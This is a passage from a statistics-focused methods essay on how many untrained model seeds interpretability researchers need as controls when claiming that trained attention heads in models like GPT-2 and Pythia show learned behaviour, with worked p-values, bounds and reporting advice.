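The steering test gives the model a grid of four pictures and forces the heads to attend first to the picture with the correct answer, then to a wrong one. The score is the difference between the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answer in the two cases. Individual random sets of heads scored between −0.34 and 0.84. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, and none stood out from the random sets it was compared with.

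The masking test prevented the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, minus the fall for a picture that didn't show the answer. Random sets always scored close to zero. The two selections compared with 250 random sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, which is 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average and implies a standard deviation of less than 0.01. In the steering test, the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, at least 20 times as large.

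All the random sets for a selection have the same number of heads in each layer, so that number can't explain the variation in steering. The amount of attention the heads normally give to the image explains only about 3% of the variation. The strength of the intervention probably matters. Kadir and Sonntag used a bias of 10,000, so large that the heads attend to almost nothing in the image except the chosen picture. In a pilot with a weaker bias, several selected sets did seem to differ from random ones.

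They also warn that earlier studies relied on single random sets, but some of their own results do too. On a separate group of tasks, they report that one random set of heads reached 73% of the steering effect of the selected heads. Another draw might have given a very different percentage.

Balogh found a similar contrast between two ways of removing heads. He measured how much removing heads raised GPT-2 small's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. If his four candidate heads specialise in repetition, removing them should raise perplexity more on sentences with repeated words than on sentences without them. For comparison, he made ten random selections of other heads from the same layers, excluding induction heads.

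| Method | Extra damage to sentences with repetition, four candidate heads | Random selections |
|---|---|---|
| Set each head's output to zero | +14.6 percentage points | Standard deviation of 219 points |
| Replace each head's output with its average | −3.7 percentage points | −0.5 points on average, ± 1.7 |

With the first method, the candidates' result is about a fifteenth of the standard deviation between random selections, so it is no evidence that they specialise in repetition. The second method reverses the sign and gives a spread more than a hundred times smaller. If the 1.7 is a standard deviation, the candidates lie about 1.9 standard deviations below the random average, which is weak evidence that they matter slightly more for sentences without repetition. Balogh treats the second method as the main one and concludes that the heads contribute to both kinds of sentence.

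The difference probably arises because some heads add nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text, and later layers depend on it. Setting a head's output to zero removes this constant vector, while replacing the output with its average keeps it. When Balogh removed four induction heads, perplexity on sentences with repetition rose by 151.5% with zeros but only 1.5% with averages. Perplexity also exaggerates large effects because it is the exponential of the model's average loss. A loss increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by 11%, but an increase of 3 raises it by about 1,900%. One or two random selections that happen to contain an important head could therefore account for most of the 219 points.

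### Models trained from different seeds

A head count from a trained model is also one draw, because another training run might have produced a different number. Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, counted heads in nine training runs of video-generation models. They scored each head that exchanges information between the 16 frames of a video by how strongly it concentrates on particular frames, on a scale from 0 (even attention to all frames) to 1. They selected a head if its score rose by more than 0.1 during training and passed a statistical test for a change in trend.

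Ha and colleagues' largest model has 1.03 billion parameters and 588 such heads. Three runs produced 75, 26 and 23 selected heads. They attribute the difference to the many heads whose scores rose by close to the threshold of 0.1, so that small differences between runs determine whether those heads are selected. In the four main runs, the statistical test alone would have kept between 226 and 496 heads, but adding the threshold reduced this to between 16 and 75.

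These totals differ too much for each head to have passed or failed independently. If every head had the same independent chance of passing, counts averaging 41 would have a standard deviation of about 6, but the standard deviation of these three counts is 29. Many borderline heads must have moved up or down together within a run. The counts for the smaller models (16 and 23 heads in one size; 17, 10 and 21 in another) are closer to what independent heads would produce.

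The extra heads in the first run were all outside the first layer, where it had 65 selected heads and the second run had 14. In the first layer, the runs had 10 and 12. The two runs shared nine selected heads with the same layer and head number, compared with 3.3 expected by chance, but the excess arose because both runs selected disproportionately many heads in the first layer. Within that layer, the overlap was no greater than chance. A second run would therefore have supported a claim such as "the first layer contains about ten of these heads", but not claims about the total or about a particular head.

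The number of selected heads can depend as much on when researchers stop measuring as on the seed. When the researchers used only the measurements up to step 38,000, they selected 15, 81 and 16 heads in three runs of the 760-million-parameter model. If the paper lists the runs in the same order each time, the run with 81 selected heads had 23 when they used measurements up to step 95,000.

Xu trained a small language model with 128 heads six times, on simple stories mixed with a task that requires recalling a code word. The method picked four to six heads in every run. In five runs the picked heads were in the last three layers, and in the other run they were all in the first layer. Removing the four picked heads in that run lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

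In a second run, Xu removed the heads with the same layer and head numbers as those picked in the first run. Accuracy fell from 53% to 25%, about as much as when Xu removed the heads picked in the second run itself, and Xu concludes that both runs use these heads. That conclusion needs another control, because head numbers don't correspond across seeds and the only random heads Xu reports removing from the second run came from the last two layers. Removing any four heads from its first layer might have lowered accuracy about as much.

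*Start Making Sense(s)* offers a better way to compare runs, because it uses nine seeds of Pythia-14M that all have checkpoints from before training. The study measures attention from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "She liked the marinated lamb". In the main release of the model, the best head gives that word 0.76 of its attention on average, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. Evenly spread attention would give "marinated" about 0.2 in this sentence, if every word is one token. One could subtract the best untrained head's score from the best trained head's score for each seed, and the spread of the nine differences would include the variation in both scores.

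A control that uses many untrained models but only one trained model leaves out the trained side. Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the count between training runs and σ_U the one between untrained models. If the researcher averages over n_T trained and n_U untrained models with independent seeds, the difference between the two averages has

variance = σ_T² / n_T + σ_U² / n_U

Adding untrained seeds reduces only the second term. Suppose σ_T is 29, as in the largest video model, and σ_U is 2, an invented figure. With one trained and one untrained model, the difference has a standard deviation of 29.1. Using a thousand untrained models would lower it to 29.0, but two more training runs would lower it to about 17.

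Researchers don't need to know what another training run would have produced if they claim only that GPT-2 small contains four special heads that its untrained architecture lacks. But if they claim that training a model of this kind produces about four such heads, one trained model is a sample of one, however many untrained models they compare it with.

### Estimating the variation from one model

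Researchers can often tell from one seed whether the number of heads above a threshold is likely to vary, because a single untrained GPT-2 small provides 144 scores, one per head. If the highest score is many standard deviations below the threshold, another seed is unlikely to change the count from zero, but if it is just below, another seed could easily change it. This check works best when the scores have no long tail, because one seed might not include the few extreme heads that appear in others.

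A similar check for the trained model is to recount the heads with slightly different thresholds. Balogh's count of four in GPT-2 small would stay the same, because there is a wide gap between the fourth and fifth heads. The heads of the large video model had no such gap. When Ha and colleagues varied their threshold from 0.05 to 0.2, every run still selected some heads, which supports the claim that such heads exist but not a claim about their number.

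Small counts also vary more in relative terms. If heads pass independently and only a small share of them pass, the standard deviation of the count is close to the square root of its average, so it is about 2 for an average of 4 and about 10 for an average of 100. Finding four heads in one model and two in another is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

For scores rather than counts, the spread between seeds has to be compared with the size of the effect. In Nakamura and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, the standard deviation between untrained seeds is 2% of the gain from training, so one seed would have been enough. For ResNet-18 it is 56%. An untrained ResNet-18 two standard deviations above the average would score 0.741, higher than the trained network's 0.727, and a researcher who drew that seed would conclude that training had made no difference.

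## How many seeds a control needs and what to report

A researcher who finds special heads in a trained model and none in an untrained one could conclude that untrained models have few such heads on average, that hardly any untrained model has even one, or that a particular trained head scores higher than untrained heads ever do. Each conclusion needs a different number of seeds. The number also depends on the detector, and ranges from one to more than 20.

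### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose a detector finds no heads in S untrained models. The true average could still be above zero, because a detector that accepts an untrained head only occasionally will often find none in a small sample. If false detections are rare and independent of one another, the number per model follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ false heads per model,

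chance of finding none in S models = e^(−Sλ)

The 95% upper bound on λ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is ln(20)/S, or about 3/S. If no heads are found, the upper bound is therefore about 3 false heads per model with one seed, 0.6 with five and 0.3 with ten.

By counts alone, one seed can't rule out an average of three false heads per untrained model. Balogh found four heads in the trained GPT-2 small and none in an untrained one. If untrained models averaged three, about 35% of them would contain four or more, so the trained model's four would not be unusual. If five seeds produce no detections, the highest plausible average falls to 0.6, and at that average only about 0.3% of untrained models would contain four or more.

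Comparing the two counts directly gives a similar answer. If trained and untrained models had the same average, each of the four heads would be equally likely to turn up in any of the S + 1 models. The chance that all four turn up in the trained one is 1/(S + 1)⁴, which is 6% with one untrained model and 1.2% with two. For the 27 heads that Balogh found in GPT-2 large, the chance would be below one in 100 million with a single untrained model that had no detections. These probabilities depend heavily on assuming that heads pass or fail independently.

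### Why the seed is the safer unit

Heads in one untrained model aren't fully independent, because they share embeddings and much of their input. The MLPs add a common direction to that input, and if it happens to raise scores on the detector, many heads may pass at once.

Suppose one untrained model in five contains 15 false heads and the other four contain none. The average is three per model, but a researcher who tries one seed finds none 80% of the time, instead of the 5% that the Poisson formula predicts. Five seeds would all give zero 33% of the time, and the upper bound of 0.6 false heads per model would then be only a fifth of the true average.

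The same problem occurs when researchers test language models by sampling several answers to each question. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing such results, cites earlier work in which standard errors that allow for the repetition were more than three times as large as the usual ones. If the standard error for a count over 144 heads were a third of its correct size, the heads would carry only as much information as 16 independent ones. An average correlation of about 0.06 between heads would cause this.

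Treating each seed as one observation avoids the assumption. Each untrained model either contains at least one false head or doesn't, and models with independently drawn weights are independent. If a share q of all seeds produces at least one false head, S seeds all give zero with probability (1 − q)^S. The 95% upper bound is therefore

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/S)

This is 95% for one seed, 45% for five, 26% for ten, 14% for twenty and 5% for 59.

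For large S this is also close to 3/S, which doctors know as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. It credits the rule to the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" The exact formula is better for small samples. With five seeds it gives 45%, while 3/S gives 60%.

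The bound on q holds however dependent the heads are, but it does not reflect how many heads pass in a model where at least one does. If the claim is about the average number of heads, a rare seed with 50 false heads matters more than a seed with one, and finding out whether such seeds exist requires running more seeds or examining the scores.

### The rank p-value and its floor

A rank p-value compares the trained model with the untrained ones on a single number, such as the detection count or the highest score:

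p = (1 + number of untrained models that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + S)

The null hypothesis is that the trained model behaves like one more draw from the untrained distribution. If so, and if there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With S untrained seeds, the chance that it ranks first is 1/(S + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 untrained seeds, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

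The test is invalid unless the researcher adds 1 to both numbers. Suppose b of m random draws score at least as high as the observed result. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that when the null hypothesis is true, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. A p-value calculated as b/m would then be exactly zero with probability 1/(m + 1). With 20 draws and a cut-off of 0.05, b/m produces false positives 9.5% of the time, almost twice the intended rate.

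The error grows when researchers run many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 random draws each, and about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero by chance. No correction for multiple tests could remove them, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. If a researcher tested each of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads against 100 untrained draws in the same way, about ten would get a p-value of zero even if none of the heads had learned anything.

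*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and proofs for these p-values in permutation tests. It also shows that the extra 1 comes from counting the observed result as one of the draws, which turns b/m into the corrected formula. The trained model belongs among the draws because, under the null hypothesis, it is one of the possible outcomes.

The corrected p-value is valid even with few seeds, but using fewer makes a small p-value harder to obtain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point in defence of its own proposal, noting that 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, though its experiments use 100. In one experiment, the researchers trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's activations) to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. At every layer of BERT, the probe did much better than guessing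 but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

The table shows what we can conclude if none of S untrained seeds produces a detection. The last column applies when the trained model also scores higher than all of them.

| Seeds without detections | Upper bound on the average number of false heads, if heads are independent | Upper bound on the share of seeds with any false head | Smallest possible rank p-value |
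|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 45% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 26% | 0.091 |
| 19 | 0.16 | 15% | 0.050 |
| 59 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.017 |
| 99 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.010 |

A rank p-value also ignores the size of the gap between the trained and untrained models, so the gap is worth reporting too. With five untrained seeds, the p-value can't fall below 0.17, whether the trained model scores slightly more than the best of them or a hundred times as much. In another experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and compared the trained model with 100 versions that kept its embeddings but had random layers. The final trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but the p-value could not go below 0.0099.

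### The highest score in each untrained model

When heads are tested one at a time, some will also score high by luck. If untrained scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is their 95th percentile, about seven of the 144 heads in an untrained GPT-2 small will pass.

One remedy is to require a smaller p-value from each test, but this takes more seeds because the number of seeds limits how small a p-value can be. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, k, requires at least 20k − 1 seeds. Kadir and Sonntag faced this limit with their 12 selections of heads. With 20 random sets for each, the smallest possible p-value was 0.048, which is too large to remain significant after correcting for 12 tests. For two of the selections they used 250 sets, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after multiplying by 12, the adjusted value they report. Testing all 144 heads of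 GPT-2 small this way would take 2,879 untrained models.

Recording only the highest score in each untrained model solves the problem with far fewer seeds. Brain-imaging researchers use this method when they test thousands of points in a scan. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests contains at least one false positive exactly when the highest score in the set exceeds the threshold. The distribution of highest scores therefore gives a threshold that accounts for every test at once. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to turn the same distribution into a corrected p-value for each point. For attention heads, the procedure is as follows:

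1. Run the detector on S untrained models and record the highest head score in each.
2. For each head in the trained model, count how many of these S highest scores are at least as high as its own.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by S + 1.

With 19 seeds, a trained head gets a corrected p-value of 0.05 if it beats every head in every untrained model. With 99 seeds it only has to beat the fifth-highest of the 99 recorded scores. The method doesn't need to assume that heads are independent, because each untrained model enters the calculation as a whole, including any correlations between its heads.

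The threshold rises slowly with the number of heads. If head scores are normal and independent, the highest of 144 is typically about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and only 5% of untrained models have a head more than 3.4 standard deviations above it. For 1,024 heads, the 5% threshold is 3.9.

For Balogh's selectivity score, this gives a lower threshold than the 3 he used. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation (TransformerLens's default weights and a repeated word always in the same two places), the highest selectivity in an untrained GPT-2 small would typically be about 2.0, and only 5% of untrained models would have a head above 2.4. His four candidates, at 51 to 146, would pass easily. The fifth head, which he left out because it scored 2.7, would probably pass too, since only about one untrained model in 200 would contain a head that high. Passing wouldn't make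 it a Bloom filter head, because a preference of 2.7 may be too weak to be interesting. A paper should make clear whether its threshold is an estimate of what chance produces, like 2.4, or a view about how strong the behaviour should be, like 3.

The method works less well when scores vary more for some heads than for others. If untrained scores in the first layer have twice the spread of those in later layers, most of the highest scores will come from the first layer, and the threshold will be too strict for heads in later layers. Subtracting the average untrained score in the same layer from each score, then dividing by the standard deviation of those untrained scores, largely fixes this.

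After testing 59 seeds, researchers can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of all untrained models contain a head that scores above the highest one seen. Engineers use the same rule for simulations. Jyrkama and Pandey's *Uncertainty, Sample Size and the 95/95 Tolerance Limit* shows how as few as 59 runs with random inputs can provide such a limit.

A limit obtained this way is safe but imprecise. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested the rule on a normal distribution, where the true 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The highest of 59 runs gave an estimate of 2.313, about 41% too high. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the search may well produce a higher limit. With two batches of equal size, the second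 has the higher maximum half the time. So a later study that finds a slightly higher score for untrained models doesn't contradict the first.

### When untrained models do contain some heads

If the detector accepts some untrained heads, the researcher needs to know whether the trained count is unusually high. Let x̄ be the average count over S untrained seeds and s their standard deviation. If counts are roughly normal, the 95% prediction interval for one more untrained model is

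x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/S)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. It allows for the uncertainty in s, which is large when there are few seeds.

| Untrained seeds | Plausible range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of s | Half-width of the prediction interval, in multiples of s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
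| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.1 |

Suppose three untrained models contain 2, 5 and 8 heads that pass, and the trained model contains 15 (all invented figures). The untrained counts have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so the prediction interval reaches up to about 20. The trained count falls inside it, although it is almost twice the highest untrained count. If ten seeds gave the same average and standard deviation, the interval would end at about 12, which would put 15 outside it. Using twenty seeds would lower the upper limit only slightly more, to about 11.4.

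Three seeds can also make the spread look too small. If all three untrained models happened to contain 5 heads, s would be zero and the interval would have no width. Even if the heads were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about √5, or 2.2, so it is sensible to use the larger of s and the square root of the average. The formula also works badly for averages below about 5, because counts can't be negative and their distribution is skewed. The rank p-value is safer for these low averages.

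A quick test of whether heads pass together is to divide the variance of the counts across seeds by their average. The ratio is about 1 when detections are rare and independent. With 20 seeds, it would rarely exceed 1.7 by chance, so a higher ratio suggests dependence. With three seeds, it could reach 3.7 by chance, which makes the test almost useless.

Researchers sometimes report a confidence interval for the untrained average instead. This interval measures how precisely they know the average, and its width shrinks towards zero as they add seeds, while the spread between individual models stays the same. In Kadir and Sonntag's steering results, for example, one selection of heads scored 0.173, while 20 random head sets averaged −0.086, with a confidence interval from −0.176 to 0.003. The selection is well above that interval, but two of the 20 random sets scored at least as high, which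 gives a rank p-value of 0.14. The prediction interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.50 to 0.32 and includes the selection's score.

### When one or a few seeds are enough

All the bounds so far use only counts, so a near miss has the same effect as a score close to zero. Scores far below the threshold allow much stronger conclusions from the same number of seeds.

A simple inequality shows how much a large margin is worth. For any distribution, the share of values at least g standard deviations above the average is no more than 1/(1 + g²). (This is Cantelli's inequality.) In a model with n heads, the average number above the threshold is therefore at most

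n / (1 + g²)

This bound doesn't require normality, and it holds even when heads are correlated, because correlations affect the spread of the count but not its average. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a margin of 54 standard deviations limits the average to at most 0.05 false heads per model. About 60 seeds without detections would give the same bound.

The standard induction test has a much larger margin than that. In GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.3 is about 480 standard deviations above the average untrained score calculated earlier, so the average number of false heads is below 0.001 per model. Getting the same bound from counts alone would take more than 4,000 seeds.

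For an architecture as wide as Llama-3-8B, with 1,024 heads and starting weights that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the margin is only about 41 standard deviations of the untrained scores. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.6 false heads, which is no tighter than the bound from running five seeds. The true figure would be practically zero if untrained scores were normally distributed, but it could be higher if they have a long tail. One seed provides 1,024 scores to check for such a tail.

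Balogh's selectivity threshold is closer still, at about 4.5 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The inequality doesn't help here because it allows about seven false heads per model. The earlier estimate that one untrained model in 2,000 would contain a false head depends on the far tail of a normal distribution, where small errors matter. The estimate is probably good enough to support his conclusion, but running 20 seeds would be a real test for this detector, whereas it would add little for the induction test.

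Using a calculation to interpret a count of zero has good statistical backing. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior distribution describing what the researcher already knew. They argue that prior information is especially valuable when the count is zero, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. For example, after ten seeds without a detection, a uniform prior puts the chance that the next seed has one at 8%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts it at 4.5%. They also warn that a 95% upper bound chosen out of caution can mislead if other people use it as an estimate. An upper bound of three false heads per model, for example, is not an estimate that each model has three.

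Even when a calculation makes the result seem certain, there is good reason to run at least one untrained model, because the calculation's assumptions could be wrong. The library might use another initialisation scheme, the prompts might be shorter than the researcher thinks, or the code might contain a mistake. If the average and spread of the model's scores match the calculation, the assumptions are probably right. Otherwise, the researcher should find out why the calculation failed before adding more seeds.

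A single seed can't reveal a shift that affects all heads in a model equally but differs between models. If there is such a shift, the spread among the 144 heads understates how far scores could move with another seed. Two more seeds are enough to detect a large shift. If the average scores of the three models differ by much less than their distance from the threshold, further seeds are unlikely to change the conclusion.

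### Variation between prompts and between seeds

Many papers report confidence intervals for head scores, but the intervals often cover only the choice of prompts. Balogh reports a 95% interval of 105 to 201 for L0H1's selectivity, based on 10,000 bootstrap resamples (new samples drawn from the data with replacement). He used one trained model, so the interval shows only how the selectivity might change with other sentences of the same kind.

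Suppose a researcher runs the same P prompts on S untrained models and averages the scores. If seeds have a standard deviation of σ_seed and prompts one of σ_prompt, and no prompt favours particular seeds, the average has

variance = σ_seed² / S + σ_prompt² / P

Let σ_seed be 0.1 and σ_prompt 0.5 (invented figures).

| Seeds | Prompts | Standard error from a bootstrap over prompts | Actual standard error |
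|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.059 |

With one seed, increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 makes the reported error ten times smaller but hardly changes the actual error. Using ten seeds with the original 100 prompts reduces the actual error much more, with a tenth of the computation.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, a method that covers both sources of variation. The researchers trained 25 copies of BERT from different seeds. The method repeatedly draws new samples of both seeds and test examples, and each time calculates the average over both. It can also compare two versions of each model that share a seed, so it would suit comparing a final model with its own step-0 checkpoint. The researchers advise caution when the baseline is a single model, because one model provides no information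 about how much the baseline varies.

Their results also show that one measure can be stable across seeds while another varies widely. They trained systems on top of the 25 models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy across seeds was 62.6%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. Gender bias, measured as the correlation between the systems' errors and employment statistics for each occupation, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

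The Multi-Bootstrap works poorly with very few seeds or when every count is zero. With three seeds, one resample in nine contains the same seed three times. If every untrained model has zero detections, every resample does too, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The bound 1 − 0.05^(1/S) is the right choice in that case.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that covers much of what to report. Under the checklist, researchers should state which kind of variability their error bars capture, with initialisation given as one example, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. Researchers who followed this advice would label an interval "over prompts, one trained model" or "over 20 initialisation seeds".

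### The cost of more seeds

Untrained models need little compute because they require only forward passes. Each of the 25 models in *The MultiBERTs* took about 1,728 TPU-hours to train. The induction test processes about 4,000 tokens, which takes around 6 × 10¹³ operations on an untrained model with 8 billion parameters. A modern data-centre GPU can do that in about a second, and filling the model with random weights will probably take longer. Balogh ran all his experiments on a CPU and could have tested 20 untrained copies of GPT-2 small on the same machine.

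Compute is therefore rarely a good reason to stop at one seed. It becomes a good reason when the researcher must train something on each untrained model before scoring it, such as a sparse autoencoder, or when the control is a trained model, such as one trained on shuffled text. The better reason to use few seeds is that more would not change the conclusion.

### A procedure for choosing the number

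1. Decide what the claim is about. If it concerns what training usually produces, untrained seeds can't establish it without several trained models as well. The steps below apply to claims about one trained model.
2. Calculate the average untrained score and its standard deviation for the actual prompts, width and starting weights, if the detector is simple enough.
3. Run one untrained model. Compare its scores with the calculation, and measure how far they lie below the threshold.
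4. If the threshold is more than about 50 standard deviations away, or the calculation excludes false heads and the measured scores agree with it, run two more seeds to check for shifts between models. Three seeds are then enough.
5. If the margin is smaller, or no calculation is available, run at least 19 seeds and compare the trained heads with the highest score in each. Use 59 to claim that at most 5% of untrained models contain such a head, and 99 for a p-value of 0.01.
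6. If some untrained heads pass, run at least 10 seeds, and preferably 20, and give a prediction interval for the count. Report the result as an excess over the untrained count, not as a behaviour that untrained models lack.

Steps 5 and 6 require fixing the number of seeds before looking at the results. Adding seeds until the p-value drops below 0.05 will produce too many false positives. The seeds used to set a threshold should also be different from those used to test it.

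### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge or repeat the control:

- **What was random:** all weights, or only some of them, and whether the embeddings came from the trained model.
- **How the weights were drawn:** the initialisation scheme, the library and its version, and the measured standard deviation of a query matrix. *The MultiBERTs*, for example, specifies a truncated normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02.
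- **The seeds:** their number and values, and confirmation that they control the starting weights and not just the prompts.
- **The count for each seed:** a list or a histogram, not only the average.
- **The highest untrained score for each seed:** this lets readers apply a different threshold without repeating the experiment.
- **The threshold and when it was set:** before or after looking at the trained scores, and with or without the untrained ones.
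- **The prompts:** their number and length, and whether the target is always in the same position.
- **The numerical precision:** small attention values can get lost in 16-bit arithmetic.

Xu is a good example for two of these items. Xu reports setting the threshold for induction heads, 50 times an even share of attention, by removing heads in Pythia 410M, and then applying it to three larger models. A later check on each of the larger models found that a lower threshold would have suited Pythia 1B better. Xu also switched to 32-bit arithmetic for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because the attention values near initialisation were too small for the 16-bit format.

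Balogh describes his control in one sentence, which includes almost none of this information. The version below shows what a full report could look like. The scores of the four trained heads are his, but everything about the untrained models is invented, as is the statement about when the criteria were set.

> We initialised 20 GPT-2 small models in TransformerLens (version X.Y) with its default scheme and seeds 0 to 19. All weights were random, including the embeddings, and the query matrices had a standard deviation of 0.029. We ran the models in 32-bit precision on the same 100 sentence triplets as the trained model and applied the same three criteria, which we had set before running any untrained model. None of the 20 models had a head that met all three, so the 95% upper bound on the share of untrained models with such a head is 14%. Almost all untrained heads met the criteria for attention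 and miss rate, so the result depends on selectivity. The highest selectivity in each untrained model ranged from 1.7 to 2.4, with a median of 2.0. The four heads in the trained model scored between 51 and 146. Each scored higher than every untrained head (p = 0.048, the smallest value possible with 20 seeds, corrected for testing 144 heads). We tested only one trained model, so we can't tell how many such heads another training run would produce.

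Most of these details could go in an appendix, and the main text could give the essential ones in a single sentence: "None of 20 untrained models contained such a head, and their highest selectivity was 2.4, compared with 51 for the lowest of the four trained heads."
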